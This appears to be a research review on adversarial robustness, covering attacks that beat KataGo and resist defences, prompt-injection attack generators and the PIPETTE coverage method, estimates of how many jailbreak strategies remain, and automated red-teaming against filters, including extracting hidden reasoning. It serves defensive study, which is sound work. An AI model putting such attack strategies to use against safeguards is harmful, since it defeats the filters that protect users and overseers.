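In Go, two players take turns placing stones and can capture a group by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a look-ahead search. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Recent versions play at a superhuman level with about 64 visits or more.

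In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could query KataGo's network to predict the replies. It trained first against an early, weak version and moved to stronger ones as it began to win. Yin and colleagues later used a similar approach for prompt injection.

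Training the first attacker took 20 GPU-days, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the attacker won 99.9% of games by getting it to end the game too early. With a simple rule against premature endings, KataGo won all 1,000 games against this attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the version with the rule, and it learned to exploit a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

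This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It still won 36 of 50 games against KataGo with ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the best professionals, so Go has a large cycle at a level of play where the spinning-top theory of Czarnecki and colleagues would predict few.

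People can learn the attack too. One member of the team, a strong player, studied the games and then won over 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. He even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a two-stone head start when he became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game in July 2026, as 천 (2026) reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*.

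### Three attempts to close the weakness

Go should be a good setting for building a robust AI system. The program plays far better than people, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the rules don't force a trade-off between playing well and resisting tricks. The weakness also seems easy to describe, since a person can teach a beginner to avoid it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences and trained new attackers against each one.

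KataGo's developer had already started one of these defences in December 2022, when a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, began from positions typical of the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues tried another defence over nine rounds, in each of which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. They also built a program from scratch on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods.

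The table shows how new attackers performed. Most started from an older attacker, so the column for extra training counts only the training used to adapt them. The next column compares the attacker's total training, including that of the earlier attackers it was built from, with the target's.

| Target | Attack | Extra training (GPU-days) | Attacker's compute as share of target's | Attacker's win rate |
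|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | cyclic | 2,223 (from scratch) | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2023 | cyclic | 1,155 | 13% | 47% at 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 1,098 | 13% | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 1,701 | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 293 | 9% | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, from the ninth round | 5,114 (all rounds) | 26% | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 |
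| After nine rounds | cyclic, new attacker | 1,237 | 5% | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 409 | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

The practice positions worked well against the attack they came from. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But adapted attackers kept winning with differently shaped rings, and one found the unrelated "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. The developer added positions from both kinds of attack in February 2024, but a newly adapted attacker still won most of its games against the May 2024 version.

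Adapting the attacker also didn't take more compute over time. It took 1,155 GPU-days to reach a 47% win rate against the May 2023 version and 293 to reach 75% a year later. A better training schedule may explain some of that drop. KataGo's training used about 8,000 GPU-days between December 2023 and May 2024 alone, but nearly all of that went into ordinary practice, so it isn't a fair measure of the compute used for defence.

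### What nine rounds of training changed

The repeated rounds are the closest thing in Go to OpenAI's flywheel. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Using 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against that attacker. Then the attacker trained until it was winning again or the budget ran out.

Tseng and colleagues also played every attacker against every version of KataGo, the same test that Wallace and colleagues later ran on OpenAI's models. With enough search, each KataGo version beat the attackers from earlier rounds, and later attackers generally beat earlier versions. The results showed no sign of cycling. By that measure the contest was escalating and KataGo was accumulating defences, but it was still vulnerable to attackers from outside the training loop.

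Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo against a new attacker, which they trained from an early checkpoint of the original attacker, before it had discovered the cyclic attack. They gave the new attacker no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo. Its training took about a fifth as much compute as the nine rounds, and it rediscovered a form of the cyclic attack by itself. It won 81% of games when KataGo had 512 visits, well above the number KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level.

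With 4,096 visits, however, the new attacker won only 4% of games, and further training didn't help. The undefended KataGo had lost 97% of games at that setting, so the nine rounds made KataGo much harder to beat when it used more search. Only the attacker that had trained throughout the rounds could still beat the final version at high search. A developer has such an attacker and outsiders usually don't, which favours the defender until someone steals or rebuilds it.

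Hardening made KataGo a weaker player, although Go supposedly involves no trade-off between robustness and strength. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the hardened version. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore see reducing the computing needed to train attacks as a main way to improve the defence, because a developer could then cover many more variants on the same budget.

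### Why the repairs did not spread

The vision transformer played at roughly the level of top professionals, but it lost 78% of its games to an attacker adapted to it and 2.5% to the original attacker, which had never played against it. KataGo's network design therefore can't be the whole explanation for the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program trains only against copies of itself.

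KataGo's developer gives a more detailed account in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. Rings that look like the same trick to a person differ in size, in what lies inside them, in how solidly their stones connect and in many other ways, with too many combinations to list. KataGo learns ordinary fights between groups well because they come up constantly in practice, but it seldom encounters rings, and its general knowledge of fights doesn't extend to them. An attacker stops searching once it finds one variant that works, so each round of training fixes one or two weaknesses and leaves the others.

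Later work has reduced the weakness without removing it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated transformer layers with the kind of layer KataGo uses, so the network could process the whole board at several stages. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues, the attack's success fell from 70% to 24%. But these games were against an existing attacker, and the work on KataGo shows that a new attacker can regain much of the lost success.

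Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a population of different opponents, as the PSRO method described earlier does. The closest test of this idea used the fighting game Street Fighter. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that froze each trained player and then trained a new opponent to exploit it. Players trained against populations were mostly harder to exploit than one trained in the single-player game, but the new opponents still learned to beat them.

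### How far this carries over to language models

Adversarial training also protects language models better against known attacks than new ones. Training a model on AdvPrompter's attacks nearly stopped AdvPrompter until the generator was retrained. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes the same problem for prompt-injection detectors, since an attacker can rerun the search against the retrained detector. The gains can still be large. In tests by Paulus and colleagues, AdvGame's training cut TAP's success rate from 48.8% to 10.0%.

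Robustness figures for image classifiers can't be compared directly with those for language models. An image attack has access to the classifier's gradients and succeeds if any of its many attempts works, so a robust accuracy of 75% means that a determined attacker fails on three images in four. A language model that withstands 75% of single attempts is far weaker than that. Adversarial training may also reduce ordinary performance less in language models, since OpenAI reports no decline in general ability for GPT-5.6, while nearly every robust image classifier lost accuracy.

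Some obstacles from Go are smaller for language models. KataGo had to learn about rings from examples, because nobody could explain the danger to it in words. A developer can tell a language model which instructions to distrust and why, and the model has already learned a good deal about deception from its training text. Both may help it recognize a new variant of an old trick. GPT-5.6's results in areas of work left out of its training suite suggest that some generalization of this kind happens, although the generator of Yin and colleagues showed that it has limits.

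The Go attackers also had the advantage of unlimited private games against a copy that never changed. Anyone who downloads an open-weight language model has the same advantage. The provider of a closed model can change it during an attack, and Tseng and colleagues list defences that do this among the ideas worth trying in Go. However, a Go attacker can only place a stone or pass, so a developer of language models has many more kinds of attack to cover than KataGo's developer did.

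## Whether a generator finds enough different attacks

A language model can fail in far more ways than a Go program, so a developer that trains on generated attacks needs a generator that finds most of those ways. A generator's attack success rate (ASR) measures how many test cases it breaks, not its coverage, which is the share of the target's weaknesses that its attacks exploit. In an invented example, a target has ten weaknesses. One generator breaks 70% of test cases by exploiting a single weakness, and another breaks 35% by exploiting five. The first has twice the ASR and supplies more training data, but a developer that repairs every weakness it finds would still have nine left after using the first generator and five after using the second.

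### Why success and coverage come apart

A generator rewarded only for success tends to repeat one strategy, the mode collapse described earlier. RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures to encourage variety, but these target wording.

He and colleagues define a strategy as the way an attack gets an agent to set aside the user's request, for instance by claiming the task is already finished. Two attacks can share almost no words and still use the same strategy. Details such as email addresses and account numbers make up much of the text, so changing them makes attacks look different. RL-Hammer met its diversity targets partly by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant text. A single attack can also combine several strategies, so a score for the whole text can miss a new strategy mixed with old ones.

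### A larger collection and a weaker defence

To test whether a higher ASR gives better training data, He and colleagues ran both generators against two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

They then trained copies of each model on each collection, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They attacked the trained copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks that were not in the training set. They used one fixed attack and two adaptive ones, TAP and the search method of Nasr and colleagues, with up to about 250 tries per task. The table shows the highest of the three ASRs. Its last column is for PIPETTE, the system that He and colleagues built to find more varied attacks.

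| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's attacks produced the more vulnerable model in three of the four set-ups, but this is weak evidence. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the largest gap, 47.5% against 27.5%, is only 19 tasks against 11 out of 40. If the two results were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The other three gaps are one or two tasks each. On Llama-8B, the two generators had also collected nearly the same number of attacks (1,783 and 1,671), so there was little reason to expect different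 results.

The 40 tasks are also unusual. He and colleagues chose them because fixed attacks had already succeeded on all of them against an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the percentages apply to known weak spots. The experiment still shows that two-thirds more attacks on Qwen3-4B brought no clear benefit, which is surprising if each successful attack teaches the model something.

### Rewarding new strategies

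PIPETTE needs a way to recognize a strategy whatever the wording. A small language model first writes a short explanation of how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task. The system turns the explanations into vectors and looks for 32 shared patterns by solving

minimize over D and Γ: ½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α ‖Γ‖₁

X holds the explanations, D holds the patterns, and Γ records how much of each pattern goes into each explanation. The first term measures how poorly the patterns reproduce the explanations. The second, weighted by α, penalizes using many patterns for each explanation. A larger language model then reads the patterns most relevant to a new attack and scores how completely they account for it. This explainability score (ES) runs from 0 for a new strategy to 1 for a familiar one.

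He and colleagues used this score to check whether the earlier generators kept finding new strategies. They built patterns from each generator's growing collection of attacks and measured how well those patterns accounted for a type of attack that no generator had seen. RL-Hammer's average score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B while it was still adding attacks. PISmith's score stopped rising after the first two of nine intervals and sometimes fell. A growing collection can't lose strategies, so the drops must come from the measurement. He and colleagues suggest that repeated attacks crowd out rarer ones when the system chooses its 32 patterns.

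PIPETTE's generator earns the usual reward for success, plus

coverage reward = success × (1 − ES)

where success is 1 or 0. A failed attack earns nothing for being new, so the generator can't profit from strange text that doesn't work.

This reward also provides a training signal when every attack succeeds, whereas plain GRPO provides none. Suppose all six candidates in a group succeed, five with a familiar strategy (ES = 1) and one with an entirely new one (ES = 0). The success rewards are all equal, so every success advantage is zero. The coverage rewards are 0 for the five familiar attacks and 1 for the new one, which give advantages of −0.45 and +2.24. PIPETTE halves these before adding them to the success advantages, so training still clearly favors the new strategy.

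PIPETTE rebuilds the patterns every 25 training steps, because otherwise the generator could find one new strategy and repeat it for the rest of training. Rebuilding them from only recent attacks could let the generator return to earlier strategies, so PIPETTE keeps its old records and adds only new ones with an ES below 0.5.

The extra variety did not lower the success rate. PIPETTE's generator broke 70.54% of the practice tasks on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on Llama-8B, more than either rival, and its coverage scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77. Training the defender on its attacks also gave the lowest ASR in all four set-ups. In total across the four, attackers broke 43 tasks when the defender was trained on PISmith's attacks, 33 with RL-Hammer's and 15 with PIPETTE's. PIPETTE's advantage is more consistent than the difference between PISmith and RL-Hammer.

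It's still unclear how much of the gain came from coverage, because PIPETTE's collections were also the largest and the generators sampled their attacks differently. The model that grades coverage also supplies PIPETTE's reward, and nobody has checked its grades against human judgments. He et al. don't treat low coverage as the only possible cause of the earlier results.

### Retraining the agent

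For both models and all three collections of attacks, training on the attacks with fine-tuning gave lower ASRs than with reinforcement learning, but it reduced performance on ordinary tasks more. Llama-8B completed 40.2% of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks before training and 15.5% after fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks.

Reinforcement learning did less damage, probably because the agent earned a reward only if it finished the user's task and ignored the injection. But because a whole series of actions gets one score, an agent that obeyed the attacker gets the same zero as one that ignored the attacker but stopped too early.

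PIPETTE adds two things. Before each action, the agent reasons about whether the latest data contains instructions and whether every action it plans serves the user's request. A judge model rewards it for doing these checks properly. The training program also gives credit to individual words in the agent's output, using the score

ln [ P(word | told to ignore the injection) / P(word | told to obey it) ]

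The developer can calculate this score during training because it knows which text is the injection. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.6 when the agent is told to ignore the injection and 0.1 when it is told to obey it. The score is ln 6, or about +1.8, and training makes the word more likely. A word that is more likely when the agent is told to obey the injection gets a negative score.

Most of the protection came without these additions. On Qwen3-4B, ordinary reinforcement learning with PIPETTE's attacks cut the success rate of one fixed attack from 46.2% to 3.6%, and the full method cut it to 1.4%. The additions helped more with ordinary work. The agent completed 60 of 97 tasks before training, 58 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 63 after the full method.

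He and colleagues then compared the complete system with other trained defences, including Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD. In the table, "fixed" is the average ASR of five fixed attacks on 420 tasks, and the two adaptive attacks used the 40 weak spots.

| Model and defence | Fixed | TAP | Nasr's search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, none | 13.5% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
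| Llama-8B, PIPETTE | 0.4% | 0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 17.7% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 0.5% | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, built-in training only | 47.3% | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 2.2% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

Fixed attacks show no difference between SecOPD and PIPETTE, but the adaptive search succeeded six times as often against SecOPD. But under attack, Qwen3.6-27B finished only 87.5% to 90% of the users' tasks with PIPETTE, down from 97.5% with no defence.

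Both adaptive attackers were fairly weak because they wrote their attacks with a model of only four billion parameters. Nasr's search succeeded on 12.5% of tasks against Meta-SecAlign here, while PISmith's trained generator succeeded on 87% of first tries against the same defence in its own paper. The tasks differ, but a trained generator might do much better against PIPETTE too. Also, He and colleagues did only one round of attack and repair. They never trained a new generator against the hardened agent, and suspect that one would succeed too rarely to start learning. Yin and colleagues overcame that problem with GPT-5.6 by training on easier targets first.

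### Whether repairs use up the stock of attacks

Better coverage helps a developer most if the number of weaknesses is limited. Software researchers argued about the same question in the 2000s, when they debated whether flaws are sparse or dense. If flaws are sparse, each repair leaves noticeably fewer for attackers to find, but if they are dense, repairs barely reduce the number and an attacker will probably find one that the defender has never seen.

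A common model of flaw-finding assumes that the rate of discovery is proportional to the number of flaws left:

discoveries per year = N × b × e^(−bt)

N is the number of flaws at the start, b is the chance per year of finding any particular one, and t is the time in years. Suppose N = 100 and b = 0.5. Searchers then find 39 flaws in the first year, 24 in the second and 14 in the third. If there are instead 100,000 flaws and searchers again find 39 in the first year, they will still find 39 in the third. A falling rate of discovery therefore suggests that there were few flaws to find, provided that people search equally hard each year.

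Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for such a fall in the records of four operating systems and could not rule out a constant rate. He also assumed that searchers find flaws in random order, in which case

chance that someone else finds the same flaw ≤ flaws found / all flaws

In the example, the upper limit after one year is 39% for the sparse stock and 0.04% for the dense one. Rescorla concluded that publishing flaws might do more harm than good, because attackers learn from a repair about a flaw they would probably never have found, and many users are slow to install the repair.

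Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, objected that Rescorla's data had unreliable dates and did not account for how many people were searching. Using better data on the OpenBSD operating system, he found two models that fitted the data and implied that the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities was shrinking. He cautioned that other models might fit equally well without implying this. A larger study of OpenBSD by Ozment and Schechter in 2006 found that the rate of vulnerability reports about old code did fall, but the decline started later and was slower than he had estimated.

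Ozment also found that different people often discovered the same flaw in Microsoft's products within a fairly short time. This would be unlikely if the stock of flaws were dense and people searched it at random, but some flaws may be easier to find than others. One security expert made this objection to Rescorla, saying that the flaws he found were much like those other people found. Rescorla (2004) replied that this was an open question that needed more study. If searchers tend to find the same flaws, repairing them protects users even when the total stock is enormous.

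Whether a model's weaknesses are sparse or dense depends on what counts as one weakness. An attack can certainly be worded in more ways than any developer can train on, but there may be only a small number of strategies. If so, teaching the model to resist a whole strategy meaningfully reduces the attacks left to find, while teaching it to resist particular wordings hardly does. PIPETTE's results suggest that training on varied strategies teaches more resistance to whole strategies, at least for small models.

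Language models differ from other software in three ways that complicate the comparison. A repair to a hosted model reaches every user at once and needn't reveal the attack, which removes most of the harm that worried Rescorla. The discovery model assumes that software changes only through repairs, but each new version of a language model may lose old weaknesses and gain others. Attack generators also make searching take much less effort, so the number of attacks found each month can rise even as fewer remain to be found.

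When a generator stops finding new strategies, that is only weak evidence that few remain. RL-Hammer's coverage levelled off on Qwen3-4B, while PIPETTE's generator kept finding new strategies against the same model. A developer using only RL-Hammer could easily have concluded that there was little left to find.

### Estimating how many strategies are still unknown

Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of what both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a pond. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If half the fish in the second batch have marks, the first batch probably contained about half the fish in the pond.

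Anthropic has published figures that allow the same calculation. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anvil, the company's automated system, which uses Claude to search for jailbreaks. Anvil attacked the same biological-weapons filters as human testers. According to a Chinese news report on the work, *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (智东西, 2026), researchers sampled records of both sets of attacks and had Claude sort the methods into 54 strategies. Anvil and the humans both used 30 of these, only the humans used 18, and only Anvil used 6.

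The humans therefore used 48 strategies and Anvil used 36. The estimated total is

48 × 36 / 30 = 57.6

This calculation is the reference's own, not Anthropic's, and it suggests that the two searches together missed only about four strategies. Taken at face value, it means that the total number of strategies is small and that a developer that combined human testers with Anvil would have found nearly all of them.

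The estimate is probably too low, mainly because the searches were not independent. 智东西 reports that researchers can give Anvil starting strategies, such as splitting a request over several messages, and these strategies may well come from earlier human attacks. Claude's training text probably also included descriptions of many known jailbreaks.

Even without such contact, both searches would find the easy strategies first. Suppose there are 240 strategies. Forty are easy, and humans find 90% of these while Anvil finds 80%. The other 200 are hard, and humans find 6% of them while Anvil finds 2%. On average, humans find 48 strategies and Anvil finds 36, with 29 in common. Those numbers almost match Anthropic's, and the formula gives a total of about 60 instead of 240.

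Another problem is that Claude drew the categories from the attacks in the sample, so a strategy that nobody tried has no category. Broad categories also lower the estimate, because they can put rather different attacks under one heading, which increases the overlap. The estimate would be too high if humans and Anvil specialized in different kinds of attack, because they would share fewer strategies, but the close contact between the two searches makes that less likely.

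A complete list of strategies wouldn't make a model safe either. KataGo's developer knew about the cyclic attack and still couldn't cover every variant. The 54 strategies also differ in how dangerous they are, so a simple count gives too much weight to methods that barely work. The median score for the severity of the resulting jailbreaks was 0.38 for strategies only humans used and 0.65 for those only Anvil used.

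The figures are more useful as a check on Anvil's coverage. Anvil outperformed the human testers in nearly every comparison of their best attacks, but its sample lacked 18 of the known strategies, a third of the total. A developer that used Anvil alone would have had no examples of those strategies to train on.

### A test with new attackers

Outsiders can find weaknesses that a developer's own searches miss. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how American and British government testers found a range of weaknesses in the company's filters before and after release. In June 2026, Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used an automated attacker on two of Anthropic's models. It drew 1,620 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5, usually within one or two revisions. These results show that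 weaknesses remained, but not whether earlier repairs had made them rarer.

A better test would have several teams build new attackers, with the same budget and no access to the developer's attacks. Each team would train one attacker against the model before hardening and another against the hardened version. The share of the teams' strategies against the original model that were already in the developer's collection would be an estimate of the collection's coverage. Any strategy that worked on the hardened model would either be in the collection, which would mean the repairs were too narrow, or be new, which would mean the developer's generator had missed it.

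Repeating the test after each round of repairs would show whether the stock of attacks is running out. If it is, new attackers will need more computing power for each success, and more of the attacks they find will already be in the collection. If they do as well after the fifth round as after the first, using strategies that nobody has recorded, the stock is dense for practical purposes. The developer would then do better to limit the damage a hijacked agent can cause than to keep paying to find more attacks.

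## Which side gains more from extra compute and money

Whether it is worth paying to find more attacks also depends on how much attackers spend. Computing power and attack tools are improving for both sides, so each can test far more attacks than before. If both double their effort, either side may gain more, and which side does can change as spending grows.

### Why extra effort can help the attacker first and the defender later

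*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models a conflict with a function F(A, D), the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. The paper examines how F changes when A and D grow by the same factor.

One of their examples is the search for zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. If a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the expected number of zero days is

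A × (N − D) / N

The fraction (N − D) / N is the share of flaws the defender has missed. The formula assumes that both sides search at random, that neither side's finds affect the other's, and that no new flaws appear. The table gives the results for a system with 100 flaws when both sides find the same number. The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the same assumptions.

| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero days | Chance of at least one zero day |
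|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 10 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

More searching helps the attacker at first, while the two sides seldom find the same flaws, and later helps the defender. The turning point here comes when each side has found half of the flaws. Anderson's example of the program with a million bugs follows the same pattern, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

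The last column is much worse for the defender. An attacker who wants as many zero days as possible does worse once both sides have found more than half the flaws, but an attacker who needs only one is almost certain to have it until the defender has found all 100.

The attacker's costs rise as the defender finds more flaws. If there are N flaws and the defender has found D of them, an attacker has to find an average of N / (N − D) flaws to get one zero day. That is 2 if the defender has found half of the flaws, 10 if 90% and 100 if 99%.

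The pattern also appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of invasions, where a defender with few troops leaves gaps in the line. France didn't extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany's invasion plan in the Second World War took advantage of this. If both sides had had twice the resources, France might have closed the gap.

More spending doesn't always end up helping the defender. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor hits 80% of the time. Then 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the missiles get through. If both sides fire ten times as many, the share stays at 4% but ten times as many missiles get through. The defender would gain from extra spending only if its interceptors covered every path to the ship, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt they could, because they would get in each other's way.

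A filter that catches a fixed share of attacks on a language model is like the interceptors. Adversarial training is like the search for flaws if each repair removes a weakness and the number of weaknesses is limited. The narrow repairs to KataGo and the debate over sparse and dense flaws are reasons to doubt both conditions.

Attack generators could also help defenders because, as Garfinkel and Dafoe point out, attackers and defenders may find more of the same flaws with automated tools than they would by hand. If both sides used the same tool and found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would have no zero days. Current generators are far from this extreme, since the one trained by Yin and colleagues did far better against GPT-5.6 than expected from OpenAI's own tests.

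### Doubling attack and defence compute

To find where language models lie on such a curve, researchers have to vary both sides' resources. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), using models from two families that ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of their tests were simple classification tasks, such as recognizing spam, where a program can check whether an attack changed the answer. Their main attack added ten word fragments to a text and improved them over many rounds of search.

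They found that attack success rose smoothly with the compute spent on the attack. To describe the relationship, they write

log₁₀ [ρ / (1 − ρ)] = a × log₁₀(κ) + b

Here ρ is the attack success rate (ASR), κ is the attacker's compute, and a and b are constants for a given model and task. The fraction ρ / (1 − ρ) is the odds of success. If a were 0.5, a value invented for illustration, a hundred times as much compute would multiply the odds by 10. An attacker with an ASR of 2% would reach 17% with a hundred times the compute and 67% with ten thousand times. A defence can lower the starting point or slow the rise, but on this curve attacks have some chance of success however little the attacker spends.

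Adversarial training also worked. In each round, the researchers created 200 new attacks on the current model and trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the ASR from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

Howe and colleagues then compared the two kinds of spending. For each amount of compute spent on training a Pythia model to resist attacks on the spam task, they measured how much compute an attack needed for a 2% ASR. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the results form roughly straight lines, which correspond to

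attack compute needed = c × (defence compute)^s

where s is the slope of the line. If s is 1, the ASR stays at 2% when both sides double their compute. If s is 0.5, doubling the defence compute raises the attacker's requirement by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubles will do better than before. The slope was below 1 for every model size, which means that attackers gained when both sides doubled. It was worse still for defenders facing a type of attack they had not trained on.

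Even so, Howe and colleagues think defenders may gain the advantage in the long run, because attacking a larger model takes more compute at any given level of adversarial training. If s is 0.5, a developer who spends four times as much on adversarial training doubles the compute an attack needs. If the developer also switches to a larger model that triples this requirement, the attack needs six times as much compute. The developer would probably pay for the larger model anyway, because customers want its abilities.

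This prediction depends on the trend continuing in models much larger than those in the study, which are all tiny by current standards. After training on attacks at the end of a text, larger models were better than smaller ones at resisting attacks inserted slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted attacks at the beginning. Howe and colleagues add that more capable models are more attractive targets.

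The slopes also compare the compute for a search, which the attacker must repeat for every text, with the compute for training, which the developer spends once. A slope below 1 may therefore be tolerable for a defender who faces thousands of separate searches. A generator takes away much of this advantage, because its owner also spends mostly up front, as in the break-even formula. However, Howe and colleagues note that more efficient ways of finding training attacks might change the slopes in the defender's favour. Tseng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Go, where finding attacks took far more compute than training on them.

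Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one about a fiftieth of its size.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much compute it takes to break language models of different sizes and at different stages of training. It reports that the benefits of scale varied with the type of attack, and that safety declined after two late stages of training, one that teaches a model which of two replies people prefer and another that rewards correct answers to checkable problems. The paper suggests this happened because the preference data contained few attacks, and because a simple reward for correct answers can make careful refusals less of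 a priority. A developer who spends more on a model's abilities alone can therefore reduce the compute needed to break it.

### What Anvil found, and how quickly

These experiments use open models and simple attacks. For current commercial products, the most detailed figures on the cost of an attack come from Anvil, Anthropic's automated red-teaming system. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. It had only "moderate confidence" of doing so by January 2027, but met the goal on October 6.

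Anvil runs many copies of Claude in parallel. Each copy attacks the target, reads the response and revises its approach. Every case therefore requires a new search, but 智东西 reports that Anvil usually succeeded more often with a more capable Claude model. Its design also mattered. With a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anthropic's previous best system completed 75. The older system lacked Anvil's tools for checking the filters' scores and exploring complicated strategies.

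On biological weapons, Anvil matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons within two days. In one of the bounties that produced those submissions, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions, plus weaker ones for three others. Anvil also found three universal jailbreaks that were more harmful than the best two from human testers, both on average and in the worst case.

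In the cybersecurity tasks, the target had to carry out an entire attack in a simulated environment without setting off its filters. Outside experts tried 22 of the 24 combinations of task and model and reported 11 successes. Anvil succeeded in all 24, and its first successes took between half an hour and three and a half hours.

Anthropic rejected nine of the experts' 11 successes because the experts had used a less protected model to write or run some of the attack code. That rule makes sense for testing one model's safeguards, but a real attacker has no reason to follow it. If a task has ten steps and a freely available model can do nine of them, better safeguards on the protected model make only one step harder.

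The third test was to get a model to reveal its hidden reasoning, the private working it does before answering. Human experts sent about 102,200 requests before they first got a substantial amount of it. Anvil needed 435, about 1/235 as many. By the time it had sent as many requests as the experts, it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The exact ratio isn't very meaningful because a first success depends partly on luck, but Anvil succeeded on too many tasks for its lead to be just one lucky guess. The worst leaks each side found were about equally serious.

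Outsiders would find it hard to copy these results at the same price. They normally can't see the filters' scores, and Anthropic ran Anvil's attacking model without its usual safeguards. When Anthropic switched those safeguards on, they blocked up to 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. So an outsider needs another model that is nearly as capable and will help with attacks.

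### How much the safeguards raised the attacker's bill

Anvil's results also show how the number of messages an attack needs changes when a defence improves. In the cybersecurity tests, most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. The largest increase was 28-fold. On the hardest set of tasks, Anvil still needed only about 2,800 messages per task on average.

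For hidden reasoning, Anthropic counted how many requests Anvil needed before half the test sessions had produced a substantial leak. The last two columns use an invented price of ten cents per request.

| Target | Requests, early filters | Requests, current filters | Increase | Cost, early filters | Cost, current filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 | 3.4-fold | $263 | $900 |
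| Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 | 3.0-fold | $125 | $376 |

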